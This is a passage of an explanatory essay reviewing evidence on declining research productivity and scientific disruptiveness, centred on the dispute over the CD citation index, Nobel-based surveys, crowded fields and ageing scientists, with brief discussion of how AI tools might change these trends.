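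Bloom and colleagues thought their count of effective researchers already allowed for differences in ability, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the count. This works only if pay closely follows ability, which Guzey and colleagues doubt. When Steve Wozniak was about to leave Hewlett-Packard to build Apple's first computers, he earned $25,000 a year, only 22% more than the average male graduate. Rising college attendance may also inflate the count by making the average graduate less able, which would hold down the average wage used to calculate it. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduate wages, so this second problem seems to be small.

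The difference between the two explanations matters most for forecasts. A decline caused by the growing stock of knowledge may go on forever, but dilution of talent has to end because research can't take up an ever larger share of the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call that part of the decline transitory. If they are right, extrapolating from past research productivity would overstate how much research will be needed in the future. However, their estimate depends on a model that infers ability from pay, which is open to the same doubt that Guzey and colleagues raise about Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment. Dilution also need not affect AI, since additional copies of an AI system are as able as the first.

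### From inventions to growth

Bloom and colleagues compare research spending directly with growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to measure inventions, and ask whether a given amount of research now produces fewer inventions or each invention now adds less to growth. They matched confidential Census Bureau records of all private American employers from 1977 to 2021 to each firm's patents.

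Research spending roughly tripled over the period, and patents per research dollar rose by about half. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar fell, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. Those companies' share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55% as patenting moved from manufacturers towards software, wholesale and professional-services firms, many of them unlisted. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices but not for wages. If wages rose faster than prices, as they usually do, patents per effective researcher rose even more than patents per dollar.

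An increase in patents could reflect lower quality, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs rose sharply with the personal computer and the internet and then partly fell back. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s.

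The second step has not weakened either. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this association was stronger in the 2010s than at the start of the four decades studied. Patents account for about a quarter of the growth in patenting firms' sales over that period. But the growth that firms had in common, regardless of their own patents, declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues can't identify the cause, but they suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large companies keep competitors from using them.

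A second Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, supports part of this picture. In manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, the effect of research on a firm's TFP rose sharply, but research also seems to have gone out of date faster as rivalry between technologies increased. When a firm profits from an invention that mainly displaces a competitor's, the economy gains much less than the firm does.

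These findings contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. Suppose an economy has a stock of 1,000 patents, and 100 researchers add 100 new ones a year. Later it has 3,000 patents, and 200 researchers add 300 a year. Each researcher now produces 50% more patents, as Fort and colleagues found. But the stock still grows 10% a year with twice as many researchers, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has halved. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per dollar don't guarantee a higher growth rate of ideas. They also report that the growth rate of the total patent stock rose over the period, which is evidence against any simple story of ideas running out. But research productivity by Bloom and colleagues' measure would have stayed constant only if that rate had risen in proportion to research effort.

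The disagreement affects how much AI researchers could raise growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank where Goldschlag works, observes that if the main constraint is low output per researcher, a large number of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If the main constraint is turning inventions into growth, more inventions will help less. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. Using AI to produce more ideas would do little about that, unless AI also changed how firms adopt and sell new products.

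### Technology and science

These studies measure only technological or economic outputs: transistors, bushels, approved drugs, years of life, patents, sales and TFP. Science appears only as an input, and often doesn't appear at all. No one has divided the growth of knowledge in physics or biology by the number of physicists or biologists, because that growth has no agreed unit. Falling research productivity in chips therefore shows that better chips took more engineering and research effort, not that discoveries in solid-state physics became rarer.

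The figures also don't separate the contribution of science from that of industrial research. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that progress in another branch of materials science may lead to a better chip without appearing in any chip company's budget, which raises measured research productivity. Part of the decline between 1971 and 2014 could therefore come from a smaller contribution by outside science, but Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that this contribution shrank. If it stayed the same, the decline occurred in the industry's own research.

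Scientific discoveries can also take a long time to affect technology, and then do so suddenly. Fort and colleagues interpret the surge in breakthrough patents during the 1980s and 1990s as a burst of ideas from a newly opened field, and they cite models in which applied research has diminishing returns until basic research opens another field. If so, research productivity could fall for decades within existing technologies while basic research laid the groundwork for the next burst, and this groundwork would not be visible in growth statistics until the burst came.

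## Citation measures of disruptive papers and patents

Science has no agreed unit of progress, but citations record which earlier work researchers use. The *CD index* (short for consolidating and disruptive) uses citations to score how far a paper or patent displaced the work it built on. A paper is more disruptive when later authors cite it without citing its sources, and more consolidating when they cite both. If AI makes research more original as well as more plentiful, this is one of the few measures that might eventually show the change.

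### Scoring a paper

Analysts score a paper by sorting the later works that cite it or its references, usually from the first five years after publication, into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

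If 5 later works cite only the paper, 3 cite both the paper and its references, and 2 cite only the references, the score is (5 − 3) / 10 = 0.2. Scores range from −1 to +1.

A score can be close to zero either because F and B are nearly equal or because the references are so widely cited that R is much larger than both. If 92 works, instead of 2, had cited only the references in the example, the score would be 0.02, even with no change in how the paper itself was cited.

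James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. It superseded earlier proposals such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, so later authors had little reason to keep citing them. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper used established theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons. It scores −0.22 because later authors kept citing its sources beside it. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes and had over a hundred citations within five years, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

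### The decline from 1945 to 2010

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and *Nature* published their results in 2023. Their main analysis covers American patents granted up to 2010 and 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 in Web of Science, a commercial database. Average scores fell in every broad field. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

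| Field | Starting average | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences (from 1945) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences (from 1945) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications (from 1980) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical (from 1980) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Most of the fall in disruption scores came early. Patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005, and scores for papers in the life sciences and physical sciences have declined only modestly since about 1980.

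Park and colleagues found the same decline when they repeated the analysis in four other databases, tried alternative versions of the index, and looked separately at Nobel-winning discoveries and at papers in leading journals. The decline also remained when they adjusted for the growing numbers of papers, authors and references, and when they compared the real scores with scores from networks in which a computer had reshuffled the citations at random. The verbs in titles changed too, from ones such as "produce" and "determine" to ones such as "improve" and "use". Titles also used fewer different words relative to their total number of words, although that ratio tends to fall as any body of text grows.

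While average disruptiveness fell, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents published each year hardly changed. If a literature grows 5% a year and the number of such papers stays fixed, their share halves every 14 years. On this account, science still produces as many breakthroughs each year as it did before, but with more and more papers and researchers. That would be the scientific counterpart of the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in industry.

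Park and colleagues attribute part of the decline to researchers' use of a narrower range of earlier work. Researchers increasingly cite the same popular papers, their own papers and older papers. Park and colleagues doubt that the easy discoveries have simply been used up, because different fields would be unlikely to run out at similar rates. But a flaw in the data that affected every field would also produce similar declines, and the starting values are odd. The average social science paper of 1945 scored 0.52, not far below the score of the double helix paper. Since most papers score close to zero, an average that high requires about half of them to score close to 1.

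### Records without references

A paper scores exactly 1 if the database lists no references for it and at least one later work cites it. Nobody can then cite the paper together with a listed reference, or cite a listed reference alone, so B and R are zero and the formula reduces to F divided by F. (Without any citations, the score is undefined.) This is what happens to the example when its reference list goes missing:

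| | Cite only the paper (F) | Cite both (B) | Cite only its references (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| References missing | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Missing references in a database can raise a paper's disruptiveness score even when nothing about the paper or its reception has changed. Old records lack references more often than new ones, so a database with incomplete records for 1945 and good ones for 2010 will show falling disruptiveness even if science stayed the same.

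Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that two of Park and colleagues' charts omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruption score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped these works from the charts, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost completely disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

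Holst and colleagues looked for the source of the perfect scores in SciSciNet, an open database, using a sample of about 40 million papers. The database listed no references for 97% of the papers that scored 1. They then read the originals of 100 such papers and 100 patents without listed references, all chosen at random, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work.

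They also explained why the original checks had missed the problem. Park and colleagues had adjusted for the number of references with a linear term, which can't capture the jump to a score of 1 at zero references. When Holst and colleagues added a variable marking papers with no listed references, the share of the variation in scores that the model explained rose from 15% to 95%. Comparing the results with reshuffled networks didn't reveal the problem either, because reshuffling keeps each paper's number of references the same. Papers with none still scored 1, and the average score fell almost exactly as it had in the real network.

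### The exchange in Nature

*Nature* published a version of this critique, with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk, on 12 August 2026, about three years after Holst and colleagues submitted it. The published title makes a milder claim than the preprint's, that artefacts "partially" drive the decline. But Vincent Ginis, who led the research, says in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after the correction, though he adds that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park replies, in a statement from INSEAD, the business school where he works, that a large decline remains even with the critics' own dataset, exclusions and statistical model.

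Both can be right, because they compare what remains with different things. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a longer version of the reply, applied Holst and colleagues' model to the original Web of Science data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. In the original figures, it had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. Roughly four-fifths of the decline has therefore gone and a fifth is left. (Missing references needn't account for all of the difference, since the model also adjusts for other changes, such as larger teams.)

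Whether the remaining fifth is large depends on what it is compared with. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and an average Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. A rise of 0.082 would also move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. But both comparisons make 0.082 look large partly because scores cluster so tightly around zero. If Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 higher than ordinary ones, on a scale from −1 to +1, the index doesn't separate them very well. The decline's statistical significance is also weak evidence that it is large, since with 22 million papers even a trivial decline would be significant.

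The average of 0.040 may depend heavily on the disputed records. Papers with a score of exactly 1 make up 4.3% of the Web of Science sample, so they add 0.043 to its average. If Park and colleagues' 0.040 is the average for the same sample, the other papers average slightly less than zero.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about databases. The share of records without references is nearly three times as large in SciSciNet as in Web of Science, and Park and colleagues traced part of the excess to items that aren't research. By their count, such items make up a fifth of the critics' sample. They include at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar pieces, 456 *For Dummies* guides, and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Among the items SciSciNet classes as journal papers, their share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which alone could explain why records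 without references became less common. Of the 100 papers whose originals Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 were also in Web of Science, which listed the references correctly for 45 of them, so the 93% error rate can't be applied to Web of Science.

The weaknesses of SciSciNet don't resolve the doubts about the original study, though, because the 972,161 papers with perfect scores come from Web of Science. Park and colleagues deliberately kept such papers because some important work cites nothing, including Dennis Gabor's paper on holography and the 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on what physicists now call quantum entanglement. Checking a random sample of the original papers would show roughly how many of the 972,161 really cite nothing and how many are database errors. Such errors also matter for the finding that the number of highly disruptive works stayed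 constant, because every record that wrongly scores 1 is counted as a highly disruptive work.

Web of Science's licence didn't allow Park and colleagues to share the records, which makes that kind of check difficult for outsiders. Holst told The Economist that his team had reconstructed the analysis anyway, but Funk told the magazine that Holst's team had done it improperly.

The two teams also disagree about the reshuffled networks. Park and colleagues object that reshuffling preserves how often later authors cite a paper's references, so the average score falls in the random networks even without any missing records. They prefer to compare each paper with its own reshuffled versions. When they add those scores to Holst and colleagues' model, the decline for papers shrinks from 0.082 to 0.044. Some decline remains, but by raising this objection they concede that the raw index can fall merely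 because citation has become denser.

### Longer reference lists

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that the index would fall even if every record were complete. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. When every author cites more earlier work, a paper's references collect more citations from people with no interest in that paper. R then grows and the score moves towards zero. The effect is easier to see when the formula is written like this:

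CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The numerator depends only on works that cite the paper and lies between −1 and +1. The ratio R / (F + B) has no upper limit, and Petersen and colleagues calculate that it grows in proportion to the average length of reference lists. In the earlier example, the numerator is 2/8 = 0.25 and the ratio is also 0.25, so the score is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. If the ratio rises to 1, the score drops to 0.125, even though later authors cite the paper exactly as before. Petersen and colleagues compare two papers that differ only in how many citations one of their references attracts. The paper scores 0.69 when that number is typical of the 1980s and 0.45 when it is typical of the 2000s.

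They also simulated growing networks of papers that cite one another, with nothing that represented a discovery. While reference lists grew, the index fell about as much as Park and colleagues had reported. When the researchers stopped the lists from growing past 34 references per paper, the decline reversed. This establishes that the index can fall without any loss of originality, but not that originality actually stayed the same.

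Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of longer reference lists on real papers from the journal PNAS (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), which introduced a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus in 2011. They compared 18,644 articles from the following years. Articles in the longer format had 57 references on average, against 41 for the others, but similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles' disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference.

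Petersen and colleagues found a tiny rise in the index across 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, after adjusting for references, citations and team size. They describe the rise as "at the level of noise". *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review that Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote, objects that 1995 is too late a starting point because the steepest decline came before 1990, and that the sample leaves out papers with fewer than ten references, which may include many disruptive ones.

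The starting date explains part of the disagreement. When Park and colleagues ran Holst and colleagues' model, 72% of the remaining decline had occurred by 1990. But the same model gives a further drop of about 0.018 between 1995 and 2010, when Petersen and colleagues find almost no change, so the selection of papers or the form of the adjustments must also matter. Petersen and colleagues think a straight-line adjustment for the number of references is too crude, because the score doesn't fall in a straight line as reference lists grow.

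### Patents that cite older patents

The cause of the missing references is clearer for patents. Park and colleagues used patent records that begin in 1976 and left out all references to older patents. One patent from 1980 cites 13 patents issued between 1958 and 1974, so in their data it has no references. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, put the older references back. The average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the average for 2010 was 0.05 either way. The omission accounts for 88% of the original decline.

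They confirmed the explanation by moving the cut-off. When they ignored references to patents from before 1986 or 1996, the same steep fall appeared at the new date. With the original cut-off, the average disruption score for 1976 would have been about 0.99, which would make nearly every patent from that year maximally disruptive.

Macher and colleagues also corrected for a change in American law. Under a 1999 act, the patent office publishes applications 18 months after filing, so later patents can cite an application instead of the granted patent. Counting these citations lowers the scores for recent years. With both corrections, the average score falls from 0.09 in 1980 to 0.04 in 2005 and then stays about level. The number of highly disruptive patents rises, particularly after 2008, whereas Park and colleagues had found it to be constant.

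With only the first correction, the average falls from 0.09 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. Macher and colleagues call this decline marginal because it covers only about 2% of the range from −1 to +1, but it is also a fall of about 44% from the 1980 value. Neither percentage measures how much less inventive the patents became, if at all.

Park and colleagues find a much larger remaining decline for patents, 0.155, when they use Holst and colleagues' model. This is probably because the model marks only patents with no listed references. A patent missing nine of its ten references can also get too high a score, but the model counts it as complete. Restoring the missing references corrects the scores in both cases.

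| Works and method | Period | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, original method, physical and social sciences | 1945–2010 | −0.36 and −0.48 |
| Papers, Holst and colleagues' model | 1945–2010 | −0.082 |
| Papers, the same model with each paper's reshuffled scores added | 1945–2010 | −0.044 |
| Papers with 10 to 200 references, Petersen and colleagues | 1995–2015 | +0.0005 |
| Patents, original method | 1980–2010 | −0.34 |
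| Patents, Holst and colleagues' model | 1980–2010 | −0.155 |
| Patents, the same model with each patent's reshuffled scores added | 1980–2010 | −0.068 |
| Patents, older references restored by Macher and colleagues | 1980–2010 | −0.04 |

Gaps in patent records also distort comparisons between countries. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) explains that inventors and patent examiners tend to cite patents from their own country, so American records alone give an incomplete citation history for foreign inventions.

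### Breakthroughs and the five-year wait

In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) of the Research on Research Institute take no side in the *Nature* dispute, which they find extremely technical and "rather fractious". They argue that shared open data would have let the two teams check each other's claims much more easily and allowed other researchers to join in. They also argue that three years was far too long to wait for *Nature* to publish the critique. In the meantime the 2023 study had become highly cited, and a Trump administration policy paper on restructuring American research funding cites it.

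The original estimate of a roughly 90% decline is no longer reliable, even though the dispute is not fully settled. For papers, a much smaller decline probably remains, most of it before 1990, and denser citation may explain some or all of the remaining decline. Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 studies that report declining disruptiveness. Many of these use the same index or databases and would share their flaws, but some rely on text or economic data, which makes them better evidence. Several studies report rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which is hard to explain if the index falls for purely mechanical reasons.

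Even with perfect data, the index wouldn't measure the importance of a discovery. A landmark 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6% of papers. Petersen and colleagues note that it had more than 200 authors and cited 452 earlier works, whereas Watson and Crick cited 6. The score is more useful for describing whether an important paper replaced earlier work in its field or built on it, and for comparing papers of similar age and length from the same field.

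Some researchers doubt even that use. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that the index has several equally defensible versions, and that nobody knows which citations reflect a real intellectual debt. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a response to a study that linked disruption to researchers' age, objects that the index ignores the many social reasons for citing. Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argue, according to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), that a high score in the social sciences usually comes from relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore one another. Their proposed causes are plausible, but they are still hypotheses.

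The index is also too slow to measure research done with AI. A five-year score takes five years to complete, so in October 2026 the newest papers with a complete score date from October 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Papers from the surge in arXiv submissions between 2024 and 2026 will have complete scores between 2029 and 2031. The published series end even earlier, in 2010 for Park and colleagues, 2015 for Petersen and colleagues, and 2016 for Macher and colleagues.

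A shorter window would give earlier results but include fewer citations, and even after five years the median paper of the 2000s had only nine. *Citations Are Late* (2026) instead looks for signs of change in the text of papers, which researchers can analyse on the day of publication.

AI may also affect the scores of papers that neither used nor studied it. A 2021 paper's score depends on what authors cited between 2021 and 2026, and many of those authors used AI tools in the later years. If those tools encourage longer reference lists, or repeatedly suggest the same well-known papers, the index will fall whether or not research has become less original.

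## Expert judgements, field canons and ageing researchers

In 2018, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to judge the importance of discoveries, instead of counting citations. They concluded that science now yields less for the money and effort spent on it. Researchers have suggested several causes: scientists have more to learn before they can contribute, new ideas get lost among too many papers, and the scientific workforce has grown older.

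### Nobel discoveries in pairs

Collison and Nielsen surveyed 93 physicists from leading departments for an essay in The Atlantic. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, each question named two Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang), and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. The physicists judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen then rated each decade by how well its discoveries did. Nanopolitan (2018) notes that they dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize.

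The first decade of the century did badly, partly because one early prize went to a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. The 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists worked out quantum mechanics, did best. UnHerd (2018) reports another good period in the 1960s and a decline since then. The same exercise for chemistry and medicine showed much less sign of a recent decline, but no acceleration.

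Even flat ratings could be bad news, because each field gets one prize a year however many scientists it has. If great discoveries had multiplied along with research input, the Nobel committees would have had more to choose from, and the winners should have become more impressive. But the survey can't detect an increase in the number of equally good discoveries. If a field went from one great discovery a year to four equally great ones, its committee would still honour about one of them, and the field's rating would stay the same.

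The physicists also judged older discoveries with more hindsight. By 2018 they had seen more than eighty years of consequences from the neutron, discovered in 1932, but only about thirty from a discovery made in the late 1980s.

The ratings stop at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen explain, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), that only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, too few to rate. They take the scarcity itself as a bad sign. Their count seems too low, since Bose–Einstein condensates (1995), the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998), neutrino oscillations (1998), graphene (2004) and gravitational waves (2015) had all won by 2018.

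A more serious objection is that prizes arrive later than they used to. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* describes a letter in *Nature* reporting that the delay between discovery and prize is growing so fast, especially in physics, that by the end of this century nobody would live long enough to win if the trend continued. This could be because there is less recent work worth honouring, but faster progress could cause the same delay. Suppose physics produced one prizeworthy discovery a year until 1950 and two a year afterwards, and the committee honoured one a year, in order. By 2000 it would have reached the discoveries of 1975, and the delay would keep growing by half a year every year, even though physics was advancing twice as fast as before.

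If there is such a backlog, some of the missing prizes should be awarded later, and some have been. In 2019 the committee honoured the 1995 discovery of the first planet known to orbit a Sun-like star. But the committee doesn't always honour discoveries in the order they were made, since it honoured the detection of gravitational waves after only two years. A backlog also explains the shortage of prizes for work after 1990 better than it explains the low ratings of the 1970s and 1980s, unless the best discoveries of those decades were still waiting for a prize in 2018.

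### Crowded fields

Collison and Nielsen suspect that science has concentrated too much on established fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest why it might be hard for a large field to change direction. They analysed 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, divided into the 241 subjects of the Web of Science database.

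As a subject published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already famous. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half had dropped from 43.7% to just over 20%.

The list of most-cited papers also changes less in larger subjects. Chu and Evans compared the order of each subject's 50 most-cited papers in successive years, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation rises from 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer.

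Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. A subject with 100,000 papers a year adds about 270 a day, so reviewers and readers can't consider each on its merits. They judge a new paper by its relation to famous work, and authors learn to present their ideas in relation to that work. New ideas also compete for attention. In a small field, a paper can gain readers gradually as people find it in other papers' reference lists, but in a large field, a paper that doesn't become famous quickly seems never to do so. Papers that eventually reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a subject with 100,000.

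The data don't establish that crowding is the cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider the possibility that new fields explore until they find a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. In that case the canon would cause the growth. However, the number of papers still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time. Even veteran researchers cited famous papers more often as their field grew, so a change of generations can't be the whole explanation.

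A field can also keep progressing while its canon stays fixed. An article on measuring protein with a dye was the most cited in molecular biology every year from 1982 until the data end. Biologists presumably cite it because they used the method, and Chu and Evans admit that molecular biology is hardly stagnant.

Papers in large subjects also get lower scores on the CD index:

| Papers a year in the subject | Share scoring above 0 | Share in the top 5% of all papers | Number in the top 5% |
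|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The numbers in the last column are the percentages multiplied by the size of the subject. A subject a hundred times as large has only about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. That would mean steeply diminishing returns to publishing, but no fall in the number of new directions.

The known faults of the index apply here too. Denser citation alone could reduce the share in the top 5%, but it can't turn a positive score negative, so the share above zero is more informative. Longer reference lists affect even that share, though, because they make people who cite a paper more likely to also cite one of its sources.

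### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the growth models), offered an explanation in 2009 that doesn't depend on how scientists cite. People must learn what others already know before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they have to train for longer or learn a smaller part of it, and specialists then need teams to do what one person could once do alone. Jones found that inventors had become older at their first invention and more specialised, and were working in larger teams.

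Teams have grown across science as well. Collison and Nielsen, quoted by UnHerd, write that the average research team nearly quadrupled in size over the twentieth century, or about 15% growth a decade.

Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied 525 Nobel Prizes from 1900 to 2008. Scientific American reports that laureates did their prizewinning work at later and later ages. By 2000, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), almost nobody in physics, chemistry or medicine did such work before 30. Only 19% of the physicists had done it by 40, and the average age in physics was 48. The main exception to the trend was quantum mechanics in the 1920s and 1930s. That fits the theory, since a new framework makes some old knowledge unnecessary and lets young people reach the research frontier sooner.

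Starting later shortens a researcher's productive career. Someone who begins independent research at 25 and stops at 65 has forty productive years, while someone who begins at 30 has thirty-five, an eighth fewer. If every researcher started later, a laboratory would need more people over time to produce the same discoveries, and research productivity would appear to fall.

But laureates may also be older because scientists are older. Blau and Weinberg, in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, put the average age of American scientists and engineers at 48.6 in 2008, close to the physicists' average of 48. They attribute most of the ageing to the large baby-boom generation. If that generation supplied most of the scientists, it would also supply most of the discoveries, even if young people had no more to learn than before.

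### Older scientists and older references

In May 2026, *Science* published the largest study of age and originality, by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and colleagues. Steimer (2026) explains in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that the team followed 12.5 million scientists who had published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020, and measured each one's academic age from their first publication. Older scientists produced fewer disruptive papers but more novel ones, which combine ideas nobody had connected before.

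The study also found that scientists cite older work as their careers go on, with the average age of their references rising by about one month a year. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before that scientist's own first paper (Pittwire, 2026). *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, reports that references are on average eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years.

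Senior scientists also influence what others cite. Cui, Lin and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions and found that older reviewers pushed authors towards older references. Laboratory heads had a similar effect on their younger colleagues.

The team compared the United States with Britain to test whether an older workforce slows the renewal of ideas. American universities could make professors retire at 70 until 1994. That year, Bunk explains, a federal ban on mandatory retirement began to cover tenured staff. British academics had to retire at 65 until 2011, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. After 1994, the references in American papers became older relative to those in British papers.

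The comparison is weak evidence, though. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* points out that the difference is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. The gap disappears in Web of Science data, where references averaged 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in Britain between 1995 and 2024. References had also been getting older in both countries long before 1994.

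Even the 0.3-year rise looks too large for the proposed cause. If scientists' references get one month older with each year of their careers, a rise of three to four months means that the average American scientist had become three to four years older relative to the average British one. That could happen within five years of the change in the law only if American science had almost stopped hiring. The explanation therefore works only if the professors who stayed on also strongly influenced what everyone else cited.

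The study's comparison between countries has a similar problem. Cui, Lin and colleagues contrast young workforces in China and India, which produce more disruptive papers, with older ones in the United States and Britain. But according to the critique, Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest in the study's own data for 2010, with 57.5% and 56% of papers scoring as disruptive. China ranked 66th with 26.9%, although Chinese, Iraqi and Nigerian scientists had nearly the same average academic age. Something other than youth must explain so large a gap, perhaps different citation habits among researchers in small, poorly funded systems.

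There is better evidence that eminent scientists can hold a field back. Cui, Wu and Evans cite a study of nearly 500 star life scientists who died prematurely. After the deaths, innovation increased in their subfields relative to those of similar stars who lived. This supports the idea that powerful individuals can block newcomers, but it doesn't show that everyone becomes less original with age.

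Studies of individual scientists disagree about the effect of age. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites work by Wray, who found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of significant discoveries. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), a study of 3 million scientists, found that those who kept moving between fields stayed innovative throughout their careers, while specialists declined. If moving between fields keeps scientists original, the problem may be specialisation more than age, and the burden of knowledge could be behind it. But the scientists who moved may have been more inventive to begin with.

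### How AI could affect each cause

AI could change some of these causes and not others. Most claims about which ones are inferences from how each cause works.

The burden of knowledge seems the easiest to relieve. A biologist who can get reliable statistical help from an AI system may not need extra years of training or a statistician as co-author. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes an analysis of more than 40 million papers, which found that scientists who adopted AI published with fewer co-authors and became research leaders nearly 1.5 years earlier than others. Both differences are what we would expect if AI eased the burden, but they could also arise because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner. AI won't shorten a career's early stages if universities keep the same degree requirements and young researchers still have to wait for jobs.

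Crowding will probably get worse if AI adds papers faster than it helps people read them. If the pattern Chu and Evans found is causal, doubling a subject from 10,000 to 20,000 papers a year would reduce the share of papers with a positive disruption score from 27% to about 22%. An AI system that can read all the new papers could help, because it needn't use famous references as a shortcut. But if it uses citation counts as a sign of quality, it will direct readers to the same canon. AI also may not lead scientists to read more widely. The same analysis of scientists who use AI found that its adoption reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63%, according to the University of Chicago.

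AI doesn't change retirement rules or how soon funders give young scientists their own grants, but it could change which papers scientists of any age cite. A tool that searches the latest literature would tend to make references newer, while a language model that answers only from its training data can't recommend papers published after that data was collected.

The number of Nobel Prizes won't change either. If AI led to many more discoveries that deserve one, the wait for a prize would grow, and a repeat of Collison and Nielsen's survey might show no improvement.

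## Growth models in which AI does research

Economists disagree about AI largely because they disagree about the values of two exponents in the idea production function, their equation for the growth of technology, and about how well computers can substitute for researchers.

### The idea production function

A common form of the equation is:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research input (usually counted in effective researchers), and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because many of the newcomers repeat what others are doing. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. When technology is twice as advanced, the growth rate from the same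 researchers falls to a half if β is 1 and to an eighth if β is 3.

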